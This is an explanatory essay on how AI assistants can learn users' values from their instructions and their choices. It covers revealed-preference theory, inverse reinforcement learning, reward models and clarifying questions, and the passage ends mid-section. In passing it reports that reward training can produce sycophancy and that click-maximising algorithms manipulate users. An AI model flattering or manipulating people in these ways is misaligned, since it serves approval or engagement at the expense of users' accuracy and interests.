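# How AI assistants learn what people value from their words and their choices

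## What it means to state a preference and to reveal one

AI assistants can learn what users want from their words and their behavior. Instructions, survey answers, settings and replies to questions are evidence of what economists call stated preferences. What people pick, accept, rate, edit or keep using is evidence of their revealed preferences, which often differ from the stated ones.

A hypothetical user, Dana, tells her scheduling assistant to keep her evenings free. The assistant then offers her three evening meetings in a row, and she accepts them all. When the next evening invitation arrives, the assistant could decline it because of what she said, offer it because of what she did, or ask her. The right choice depends on what her instruction and her acceptances are evidence of.

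### Preferences and the evidence for them

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four everyday senses of "prefer". Dana may enjoy a quiet evening more than a meeting. She may judge it better, either in one respect or in every respect she thinks relevant. "Preference" can also mean favouring, as when a hiring rule gives one group a better chance, or just choosing, as when a diner picks soup over salad. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, the judgement that takes in every relevant respect. That sense also fits an assistant's task, so a preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Dana might enjoy free evenings, think them good for her family and bad for her career, and still have to work out how those considerations add up. Such a ranking takes more thought than a comparison of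 enjoyments and is easier to get wrong.

A stated preference is what a person says she wants. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices by assuming that she chose what she preferred. Both are evidence of how she ranks her options, not two competing desires.

This mistake has a respectable precedent in economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition nobody can choose against her own preference, so Dana's case is not a puzzle because she prefers the meetings. Most economists have not gone that far. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so Dana may accept a call only because she expects it to last ten minutes. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such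 as which lottery prize to win.

Revealed preference survived as a method of inference. In its simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who picked X from a set that also contained Y. Economists have further tests for whether many such choices fit a single ranking. Online, the usual stand-in for choice is engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, viewing time or session length. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers on recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

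What people say and what they choose may not match what is good for them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, with normative preferences, which represent that person's actual interests. A related idea is the considered preference, which is what a person would want after reflection and with the relevant information. One philosophical version requires the person to deliberate thoroughly, calmly and without errors of reasoning. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out what anyone's considered preferences are.

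### Ratings, edits and other mixed cases

Much of the feedback users give an assistant falls somewhere between stating a preference and revealing one. If Dana gives a thumbs-up to the assistant's plan for her week, she is reporting an opinion, and her calendar stays the same. But developers use such ratings in training as if they were choices. They build a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons or ratings to predict which output they will prefer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. If people give higher ratings to answers that please them, this training can produce sycophancy, in which the assistant tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

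Researchers disagree about whether ratings are stated or revealed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compares what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with how the same people rated 29,347 responses, and it treats the ratings as revealed preferences. Both labels are defensible, because a rating commits a person to less than a purchase or an accepted meeting does, but it is a reaction to something concrete, unlike an abstract list of priorities. Readers of such studies therefore have to check what the researchers compared the ratings with.

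An edit is mixed in the opposite way. When Dana drags a meeting from seven o'clock to four, she changes her calendar and also gives the assistant a hint about other evenings. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general account of such signals, using robots as examples. They model each signal as a choice from a set of options, which is often implicit, and work out what each option implies about the robot's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. They treat a reward of +1 or a punishment of −1 as a comparison with what the person expected, because studies have found that people reward and punish this way. On this account, a thumbs-down from Dana might mean only that last week's plan was better.

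Words can be read the same way, because an instruction is a choice among the things a person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the order "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that. Likewise, an assistant could keep Dana's evenings free by refusing every meeting at any hour, but she did not ask for that, which is evidence that she does not want it.

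### From choices to values: the logistic choice rule

To treat a choice as evidence of what someone values, a system needs a model of how people choose. The models in this field start from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the person's own standards. The reward function depends on the hidden objective, θ, which describes what the person values and which the assistant does not observe. For Dana, θ might consist of three weights, for rest, her colleagues' convenience and progress on her project. The reward function uses these weights to score any evening she might have.

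People do not always pick the option with the highest score. The logistic choice rule, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality, allows for this:

P(choose a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

Here u(a) is the value of option a, the sum is over every available option b, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose an assistant offers two drafts of an email, and the user values the short one at 2 and the long one at 1. With β = 0, she picks the short draft half the time. With β = 1 she picks it 73% of the time, with β = 3 it is 95%, and with β = 10 she almost always does. Jeon and colleagues note that as β grows without limit, a choice becomes a hard constraint, meaning that the option she took must be worth at least as much to her as any she left. This is the economists' simple rule, which therefore assumes that people never choose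 an option they value less than another on offer.

A system can also use the rule in reverse, to infer θ from a choice. It starts with some belief about which values of θ are likely, asks how probable the observed choice would be under each, and shifts its belief towards those that made the choice most probable. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in this or a similar way is called inverse reinforcement learning. An assistant could apply the same calculation to Dana's instruction and her acceptances together. How far its belief moves depends on β. When β is near zero, a choice carries almost no information, because it is about equally probable under every θ. When β is large, three taps on "accept" can leave little doubt about θ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiments,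 that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inference.

In the formula, only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so a user with β = 1 and values of 2 and 1 behaves exactly like a user with β = 0.5 and values of 4 and 2. We therefore can't tell from a user's choices alone whether she has a mild preference that she follows carefully or a strong one that she follows carelessly. This is a small example of an identifiability problem, in which no amount of the same kind of data can single out one objective from its rivals.

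### Why words and choices come apart

The logistic rule treats bad choices as random errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people systematically depart from the best option, such as by weighing losses more heavily than gains or by answering differently when the wording changes. The rule also doesn't explain why a person's words might be inaccurate, and Dana's case could have at least eight causes.

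| Cause | How it might have worked for Dana | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She taps "accept" without noticing the hour | The choice |
| Temptation | Saying yes clears the request now, and the cost comes at seven | The choice |
| Ignorance | She does not know that noon was possible | The choice, sometimes the words |
| Social pressure | Her manager sent the invitations | The choice, unless pleasing the manager is part of what she wants |
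| Wish to look good | She likes to be someone who guards her evenings | The words |
| Inability to articulate | She meant "unless the client is abroad" and left it out | The words |
| Change of mind | A new project has begun since she gave the instruction | Neither, but the words are out of date |
| Different options in view | She had meetings in general in mind when she spoke, and one particular meeting when she accepted | Neither |

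Research on people has long documented some of the ways in which stated and revealed preferences can mislead. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists ignorance, addiction and severe discounting of the future among the reasons why people choose what harms them. He adds that people with few opportunities may come to want less because they have adapted to having little. This adaptation can distort both what they say they want and what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises work in economics and marketing according to which stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers.

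*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written instructions, and attributed this to the difficulty of expressing preferences as text. People may also misjudge what influences their choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found large gaps between self-report and behaviour in the participants whose answers were the most stable. The likely reason is that they relied on very few features of a case but named more as relevant.

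The last row of the table is easy to overlook because it involves no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. She chooses partly out of politeness, and what is polite depends on what else is on offer. The logistic rule cannot reproduce this if it scores only the fruit, because adding an orange does not change the odds between "apple" and "nothing".

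Dana's three acceptances fit every row, so the conflict alone does not tell the assistant which side to believe.

### Six targets and four views

What the assistant should believe also depends on what it is trying to serve. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, each with a weakness that leads to the next.

- Instructions: the assistant does what Dana tells it to do. It refuses every evening meeting, even one she would hate to miss, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for.
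- Expressed intentions: it does what she means. It lets an emergency through, but what she means may itself rest on bad information.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour suggests she prefers, and keeps offering evening slots. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, however, and some of her choices may harm her.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed. A fully informed person can still want to harm herself or others.
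- Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for her, her sleep included. This leaves open how to weigh her interests against other people's.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Her colleagues' claims now count too, and somebody has to decide whose values apply.

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the list to assistants and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the list to classify technical methods. It places inverse reinforcement learning under revealed preferences, and suggests that methods that try to remove cognitive biases might count as attempts to capture informed preferences.

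On what an assistant should learn from, there are four main views.

One view is that the assistant should learn from choices, which corresponds to Gabriel's revealed preferences. On this view, Dana's acceptances are a better guide than her instructions, because she has to give up an evening when she accepts a meeting.

Gabriel's categories of instructions and expressed intentions support relying on what people say. Dana can use words to set a rule for her later self or to explain an exception, and an assistant that overrules her because of three taps takes away her ability to do either.

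Treating words and choices as evidence of one hidden objective is a way of finding a target. It could be used for several of the targets in the list, so it has no entry of its own. The assistance game formalizes this approach as a model of a person and a machine that share one reward function, which only the person knows.

Some critics take neither words nor choices at face value and look instead to informed preferences, interests or values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a general assistant to follow the ideal of a good assistant, under standards negotiated by everyone with a stake. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current training methods wrongly treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed.

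## The case for learning from what people choose

According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson probably made his 1938 proposal mainly because economists widely thought nobody could measure utility, which left any theory built on it short of evidence. Purchases were easier to record. Similarly, developers of AI assistants cannot look up users' hidden objectives but often have long records of their choices.

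Supporters of learning from choices argue that a choice usually involves giving something up, as Dana's acceptances do, while stating a preference does not. Choices also reveal trade-offs that people struggle to describe. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to balance one aim against another. Engineers have the same trouble and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, often spend a lot of effort adjusting a hand-written reward function until it produces the behaviour they want. Finally, an assistant can observe choices without interrupting its user, and one that manages a calendar for six months may see hundreds of them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* gives the view some direct support, since it found that choices conveyed people's preferences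 to an AI better than written instructions did.

### What consistent choices reveal

Samuelson's central condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks x when y is available, she must never pick y alone when x is available. For a shopper, an option is available if she can afford it.

Suppose Dana spends $100 a week on taxi rides and restaurant meals, and the prices change between two weeks.

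| | Taxi ride | Meal | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $10 | $20 | 2 rides, 4 meals | $100 | $80 |
| Week 2 | $20 | $10 | 4 rides, 2 meals | $100 | $80 |

In week 1 she bought two rides and four meals, though she could have bought four rides and two meals and had $20 left over. Her purchase reveals that she prefers two rides and four meals. In week 2 she bought four rides and two meals, though she could have bought two rides and four meals for $80. The two choices violate the weak axiom, and no stable ranking in which more is better can explain both.

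If she had bought one ride and eight meals in week 2, there would be no contradiction, because that combination would have cost $170 in week 1, more than she could afford then. An observer would also learn that she would give up one of her two rides to have eight meals instead of four.

The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, but a contradiction can run through a longer chain, in which a shopper reveals that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 deals with chains of any length. It applies to a finite list of prices and purchases, which is all that anyone ever has. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain, such a list fits a utility function that rises with every good if and only if it contains no cycle of this kind in which at least one preference is strict. An equivalent test is to look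 for a number u for each purchase and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of purchase s at the prices of t − cost of purchase t at those prices)

Here u is the utility of a purchase and λ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth at the time. For the purchases in the table, the test requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Each utility would have to be smaller than the other, so no numbers satisfy both conditions. With one ride and eight meals in week 2, the conditions become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 70λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Setting u₁ = 0, u₂ = 20 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. A computer can run this check quickly on much longer lists, and any numbers it finds can be used to build a utility function that explains every purchase.

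The theorem assumes that more is better. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits any data, because a person who is indifferent between everything might buy anything. The assumption is reasonable for groceries, but an assistant that schedules meetings or drafts emails has no such rule to start from. Even data that pass the test usually fit many utility functions.

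### From purchases to reward functions

The best-known statement of the view in AI comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain what those are, and should treat human behaviour as "the ultimate source of information" about them. This claim is weaker than Samuelson's because Russell treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, so people can have preferences they never act on. "Behaviour" can also include speech. Russell does not recommend maximising engagement, and he warns that algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably.

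Inverse reinforcement learning turns this idea into a method. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, consider someone who acts in a series of situations, where each action affects which situation comes next. They assume that her behaviour is optimal and ask which reward functions would make it so. These functions must satisfy a set of inequalities, which require that in every situation the action she took leads to at least as much expected reward, now and later, as any other action open to her.

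A single decision is enough to show how this works. A driver can choose between three routes to work.

| Route | Minutes | Junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 30 | 2 |
| Town centre | 25 | 12 |
| Motorway | 35 | 0 |

Suppose that each minute of driving lowers her reward by 1 unit and each junction lowers it by c units, and that she takes the ring road. For the ring road to be at least as good as the town centre, 30 + 2c must be no more than 25 + 12c, so c is at least 0.5. For it to be at least as good as the motorway, 30 + 2c must be no more than 35, so c is at most 2.5. A junction therefore bothers her as much as 0.5 to 2.5 minutes of driving. She may never have thought about junctions in this way, but an assistant could use the estimate to choose a route in a city she has never visited, where a record of her usual turns would not help.

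The inequalities have the same weakness as Afriat's test without its assumption, because a reward function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour. Fixing the penalty for a minute at 1 rules out that solution here, but every value of c between 0.5 and 2.5 still fits. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from the alternatives. In this example, c would be about 0.83, or 50 seconds per junction, which makes the ring road better than both other routes by the same amount. This is a convenient way to choose a value, but the driver's behaviour gives no reason to think 50 seconds is more likely than two minutes.

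The assumption of optimal behaviour causes a further problem. Suppose that over ten mornings the driver takes the ring road seven times, the town centre twice and the motorway once. If all ten choices were optimal, only zero costs for both minutes and junctions would fit them. The maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for such variation by applying the logistic choice rule to whole courses of action:

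P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Σ exp(θ·f(r))

The sum is over every available route r, f lists a route's features (here its minutes and junctions), and θ holds the weight on each feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that this rule can be justified as the maximum-entropy distribution that matches certain facts about the observed behaviour, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond those facts.

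The driver averages 29.5 minutes and 3.8 junctions a morning. The system starts with trial weights, calculates the averages they predict, and compares these with the real ones. If the weights predict too many junctions, it increases the penalty on junctions and tries again. It stops when the averages match, at which point avoiding a junction is worth about 44 seconds to her. Including her three unusual mornings as evidence has narrowed a wide range to a single estimate. That estimate depends on the logistic rule being a good description of how she varies, so it is wrong if she took the town centre route twice because she had to drop off a parcel.

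### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models mostly use a simpler method, because they can collect short comparisons more easily than long records of one person's behaviour. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model then gives each answer a score r. The logistic rule, with β set to 1, converts the difference between the scores into a probability:

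P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces the loss

loss = −log P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

Suppose the reward model gives a detailed answer a score of 2 and a brief one a score of 1, so that the detailed answer has a 73% chance of winning, the same as the short email draft earlier. If the rater picks the detailed answer, the loss is 0.31 and the scores barely need to change. If the rater picks the brief one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns which features of an answer tend to win, without any rater having to say how much brevity is worth compared with detail.

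The logistic rule depends only on the differences between scores, so we can use scores to predict which of two answers to the same prompt people are likely to prefer, but not to tell whether either answer is good.

The method also hides inconsistency that Samuelson and Afriat would have detected. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all three choices. The reward model minimizes its loss by scoring the answers equally, which predicts each comparison at 50% and gives a loss of 0.69. The result is the same whether one confused rater made all three choices or three consistent raters with different tastes made one each.

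Raters also have little at stake when they compare responses. Someone who prefers a flattering review of a business plan in a rating task will not have to run the business. The argument that choices are informative because people have something at stake supports learning from purchases and accepted meetings much more than it supports training reward models on comparisons. And people can regret even choices in which they had a lot at stake.

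### Sen's guest and the description of options

In 1973, the economist Amartya Sen wrote that the revealed preference approach rests on "the assumption of revelation" and does not do away with underlying preferences (quoted in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that choices are consistent or inconsistent only in relation to something outside them, such as a person's objectives, values or norms.

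His best-known example is a polite guest who leaves the apple when there is only one in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Formally, she has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which violates the weak axiom even though her behaviour makes sense. An assistant that saw only the first choice might conclude that she dislikes apples.

The set of options can also matter for reasons other than manners. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because the offer would change their view of the company. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (Baccelli, 2013) discusses Sen's case of a reader under an authoritarian regime who reads the official newspaper when a dissident one is also available, but reads nothing when the official paper is the only one. Similarly,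 a user who rejects the only hotel her assistant suggests may be objecting to the lack of choice.

The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, and a guest who ranks them differently has not contradicted herself. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, give a more formal version. They list which options a norm forbids in which situations, and require the chosen option to be at least as good as every option the norm permits. The guest passes this test because the norm forbids taking the last apple.

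This flexibility can leave the theory compatible with any choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options, his preferences are no longer circular, and any other choices could be made consistent in the same way. Bossert and Suzumura's method can be misused similarly, since an observer could explain any choice by claiming that a norm forbade everything else.

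To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Baccelli argues that some redescriptions are well founded, such as saying that the newspaper reader cares which papers he can choose from. Both suggestions are sensible, but they depend on a view about what people have reason to care about, which we can't learn from their choices alone.

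Developers also face a practical problem, because someone has to decide which details of a situation the system should record, and each new detail leaves fewer comparable choices to learn from. With ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the manager sent the invitation and whether another time was free, there are 1,024 kinds of evening meeting, and Dana has accepted three meetings. To learn anything from them, the system must assume that most of those details do not matter or that their effects combine in some simple way.

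### Hausman's objection and the chooser's beliefs

Choices also depend on what people believe. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the problem with Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive and he could still elope with her, so defining preference by choice would wrongly imply that he preferred death to eloping.

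One defence is that economists use "preference" in a technical sense that has nothing to do with what Romeo wanted, but this does not help anyone who needs to predict what a person will do next. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An assistant that concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would order him more of it.

The better reply is that an assistant can treat both what the person wants and what she believes as unknown, and look for combinations that explain her choices. But different combinations can explain the same choices equally well. Suppose the driver had heard, wrongly, that roadworks would make the town-centre route take 45 minutes. The ring road would then look better to her even if she did not mind junctions at all, so the lower limit of half a minute per junction would no longer hold. Seeing her take the ring road on more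 mornings would not show whether she dislikes junctions or has bad traffic information. Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably solve problems of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof of this for the related problem of separating what people want from how well they choose.

Beck discusses a proposal by the philosopher Johanna Thoma to build beliefs into the description of the options. An economist would describe Sam's option as "eating what he takes to be avocado cream" and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change his choice. Beck objects that those are the features Sam's preferences respond to, so the economist needs to know about his motives after all. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to define preferences by choices, but it matters less to the developer of an assistant, who already assumes that the user has a hidden objective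 and can use any evidence about it.

But the assistant needs evidence of what the driver believed. If her navigation app displayed a travel time of 25 minutes for the town centre, the app has a record of that, but not of whether she read or believed it. The simplest way to find out is to ask her. This gives up part of the advantage of learning from choices, since the assistant has to interrupt her and interpret what she says.

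## The case for learning from what people say

An assistant that asks the driver what she has heard about the roadworks gets an answer that no record of her turns contains. Supporters of learning from words think that much of what an assistant needs to know is likewise missing from records of what people do.

People can say what they want in situations where they have never made a choice. If Dana says "no evening meetings unless the client is abroad", that one sentence settles all 1,024 kinds of evening meeting in the earlier example. *Should I State or Should I Show?* reports results that favour choices, but notes that a statement can in principle be as precise as the speaker likes. Researchers in transport and marketing developed stated-preference surveys largely because they had to predict demand for expensive products that did not exist yet.

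What people say can also help an assistant learn which feature of a choice matters to them when several features always occur together. If all of Dana's evening invitations come from her manager, the assistant can't tell whether she is pleasing the manager or doesn't mind working in the evening, however many she accepts. It could find out by asking her one question about an evening meeting with somebody else.

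Prohibitions are especially hard to learn from choices. Suppose Dana never wants anyone outside her company to see her calendar. To learn this from her behaviour, the assistant would have to offer to share the calendar, or share it and see her reaction. But she can tell the assistant the rule on the first day, before it has done any harm.

Finally, people keep more control over what an assistant believes about them if it relies on what they tell it. Dana can read a sentence about herself and correct or delete it, but she can't do that with weights inferred from six months of acceptances. Her control is still incomplete, because a model can infer more from what she writes than she meant to disclose. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, warn that a little information about a user can sometimes predict a broader range of personal characteristics.

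### Standing instructions and written profiles

The simplest way to use people's words is to store them and add them to the model's context, the material it receives before it answers, with every new request. ChatGPT has had a settings page for such standing instructions since 2023. The model's parameters stay the same, so an edit takes effect in the next conversation without retraining. A written profile works the same way, whether the user wrote it or the assistant compiled it from earlier conversations.

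A user profile can also protect an assistant's choices from other influences. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models chose between products with matching ratings and prices. Nudges strongly affected many of the models' choices, but an explicit user profile suppressed the effect.

The model still has to apply what it reads. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o often made guesses that contradicted answers they had already received, and that this got worse as the conversation grew. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Models also differ in how much weight they give to instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that Claude was more likely than GPT to follow written instructions when past choices pointed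 to a different lottery.

A bigger problem is that people leave things out. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that a valid email address should end in ".com or co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". But in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, instructions that an AI wrote in the participants' place predicted the participants' choices about as well as their past choices did. Informative instructions were therefore possible, but people needed help writing them.

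### Asking the most useful question

An assistant can give that help by asking questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the condition, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for people to judge. The address "user@domain.edu" is one such case, and asking about it would have exposed the missing exception at once.

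The researchers then gave each person new cases and measured how much probability the model assigned to that person's answers. In 6 of 10 comparisons across 388 participants, the model predicted answers better from the interviews than from a paragraph written by the user. Yes-or-no questions worked better than the paragraph in all three topics, though the study was too small to confirm this for the moral topic. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and the interviews did not seem to change their opinions.

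GPT-4 chose its questions because the prompt told it to be informative, without calculating how much it would learn from each one. Choudhury and colleagues add that calculation. Their system first generates many guesses about the user's hidden objective θ and discards those that contradict her earlier answers. It then drafts several questions and computes the expected information gain of each question x:

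EIG(x) = H(answer to x) − average over θ of H(answer to x, given θ)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer known in advance has an entropy of 0. The system asks the question with the largest gain, adds the answer to its record and repeats the process.

Suppose an assistant is booking a flight and thinks four possibilities are equally likely: the traveller minds long layovers, early departures, both or neither.

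| Question | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if θ were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like a reasonable price? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you mind both layovers and early departures? | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Do you mind long layovers? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aisle or window? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer to the last question is unpredictable but has nothing to do with layovers or departures. According to Choudhury and colleagues, earlier systems generally used only the first column of numbers, so they would have rated the seat question as highly as the one about layovers. In a test on film preferences, a version that used only that column did no better than a model told to ask something informative. The full method did better there, and in games of Twenty Questions it raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simple prompting. Without the step that discards contradictory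 guesses, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. However, language models played the users in all these tests, and real people are likely to give vaguer answers.

M R and colleagues value a question by how much the assistant expects the answer to improve the final result, rather than by how much uncertainty it removes, because some uncertainty does not matter. In their example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

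To train a model on this principle, they removed some of the details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the simulated user answered one question for each missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model 78%. Neither recovered more than 15% without asking questions, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

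They then tested the model on 76 people, each of whom tried to reproduce photographs with an image generator. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and got results closer to the photograph, though the average gain in image similarity was small (0.016 against 0.009, on a scale where identical images score 1). They gave longer answers but finished sooner. These participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted, whereas Dana may have to work out what she thinks about evening meetings while she answers.

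Other recent work applies the same idea to particular tasks. The shopping assistant in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) chooses questions by information gain and is more likely to find the customer's preferred product, given a fixed list of products. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate an ideal questioner, but the models did not improve on kinds of task left out of the training. *PrefDisco* (2025) found that a fixed number of exchanges helped models fit their answers to users' preferences in social reasoning but made the fit worse in maths and science.

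### Inverse reward design

Sometimes an assistant has only the user's instruction. *Should I State or Should I Show?* describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent finds a cheap, nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. She would have ruled out such a layover if she had thought of it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to handle such cases. They treat a stated objective as evidence of what its author wants, and as good evidence only for the situations she had in mind. Their method applies to reward functions that engineers write for robots, but the reasoning works for the traveller's instruction too. It assumes that people tend to choose instructions that would lead to good results in the situations they imagine:

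P(s | θ) = exp(β θ·f(s)) / Σ exp(β θ·f(s′))

Here s is the instruction she gave, and the sum is over every instruction s′ she could have given. The term f(s) lists the features of the flight that the assistant would buy in the situation she imagined if it followed s literally. This is the logistic choice rule again, with instructions as the options. The assistant then reverses it:

P(θ | s) ∝ P(s | θ) × P(θ)

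Suppose the traveller imagined two flights, both with a two-hour layover. One costs $1,400, and the other costs $1,900 and has a roomier seat. She could have said "buy the cheapest flight", which would get her the first, or "buy the most comfortable flight", which would get her the second. The assistant considers three equally likely possibilities: she cares only about price, she would also pay $25 to avoid each hour of layover, or she would pay $800 for the roomier seat. In this example, β is 1 and values are in hundreds of dollars.

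| What she cares about | Chance she would say "cheapest" | Belief after she says it |
|---|---|---|
| Price only | 99% | 49% |
| Price and layovers | 99% | 49% |
| Price and a roomier seat | 5% | 2% |

Her instruction nearly rules out the third possibility, because someone who wanted the roomier seat would have asked for comfort. It doesn't help distinguish between the first two, because both imagined flights had the same layover, so she had no reason to mention layovers even if she hates them.

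The assistant now finds a third flight, for $1,150 with a 19-hour layover. It is $250 cheaper than the $1,400 flight but adds 17 hours of waiting. If she cares only about price, she gains $250. If she dislikes layovers, avoiding the extra wait is worth $425 to her, so she loses $175. An assistant that takes the instruction literally buys the third flight, and so does one that averages over its beliefs about her preferences, because the average gain is about $42. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the system choose the option whose worst case is best, measured against a reference point such as the result the instruction's author expected. With the $1,400 flight as the reference, the assistant buys that flight, which wastes $250 if she cares only about price.

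"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test of the method in a simulated world where a robot had to reach a target and stay off the grass. The designer had imagined a map without lava, so the reward function did not penalise lava, but it covered 5% of the new map. A robot that followed the reward function exactly as written often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even in versions where the designer had given the robot no way to label lava as a separate kind of terrain.

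In an approximate version, the system works out what the instruction would produce in the imagined situation, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if it had observed the instruction's author choose that result β times. β is larger when she is assumed to be more reliable at giving good instructions.

The method has several weaknesses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, including an unexpected pot of gold. A cautious travel assistant might likewise reject a cheap ticket with a long stop in a city the traveller has always wanted to see. The method also shares the logistic rule's assumption that mistakes are random, though people may repeatedly leave out the same thing. Finally, the assistant has to know which flights the traveller had in mind, and these aren't on record the way an engineer's test environment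 is. If it wrongly assumes that she had seen the 19-hour layover, it will infer from her silence that she finds it acceptable.

For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be important. The travel assistant can use the calculation to choose its question. It should ask about layovers, because they are the only thing that both distinguishes the two leading possibilities and changes which ticket it should buy.

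### The objection that talk is cheap

The usual economic objection to learning from what people say is that they can say anything without consequence. A traveller might say she would pay $300 more for a direct flight and then refuse to pay $100. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and they measure it by comparing what people say they would pay with what they or similar people pay when the money is real.

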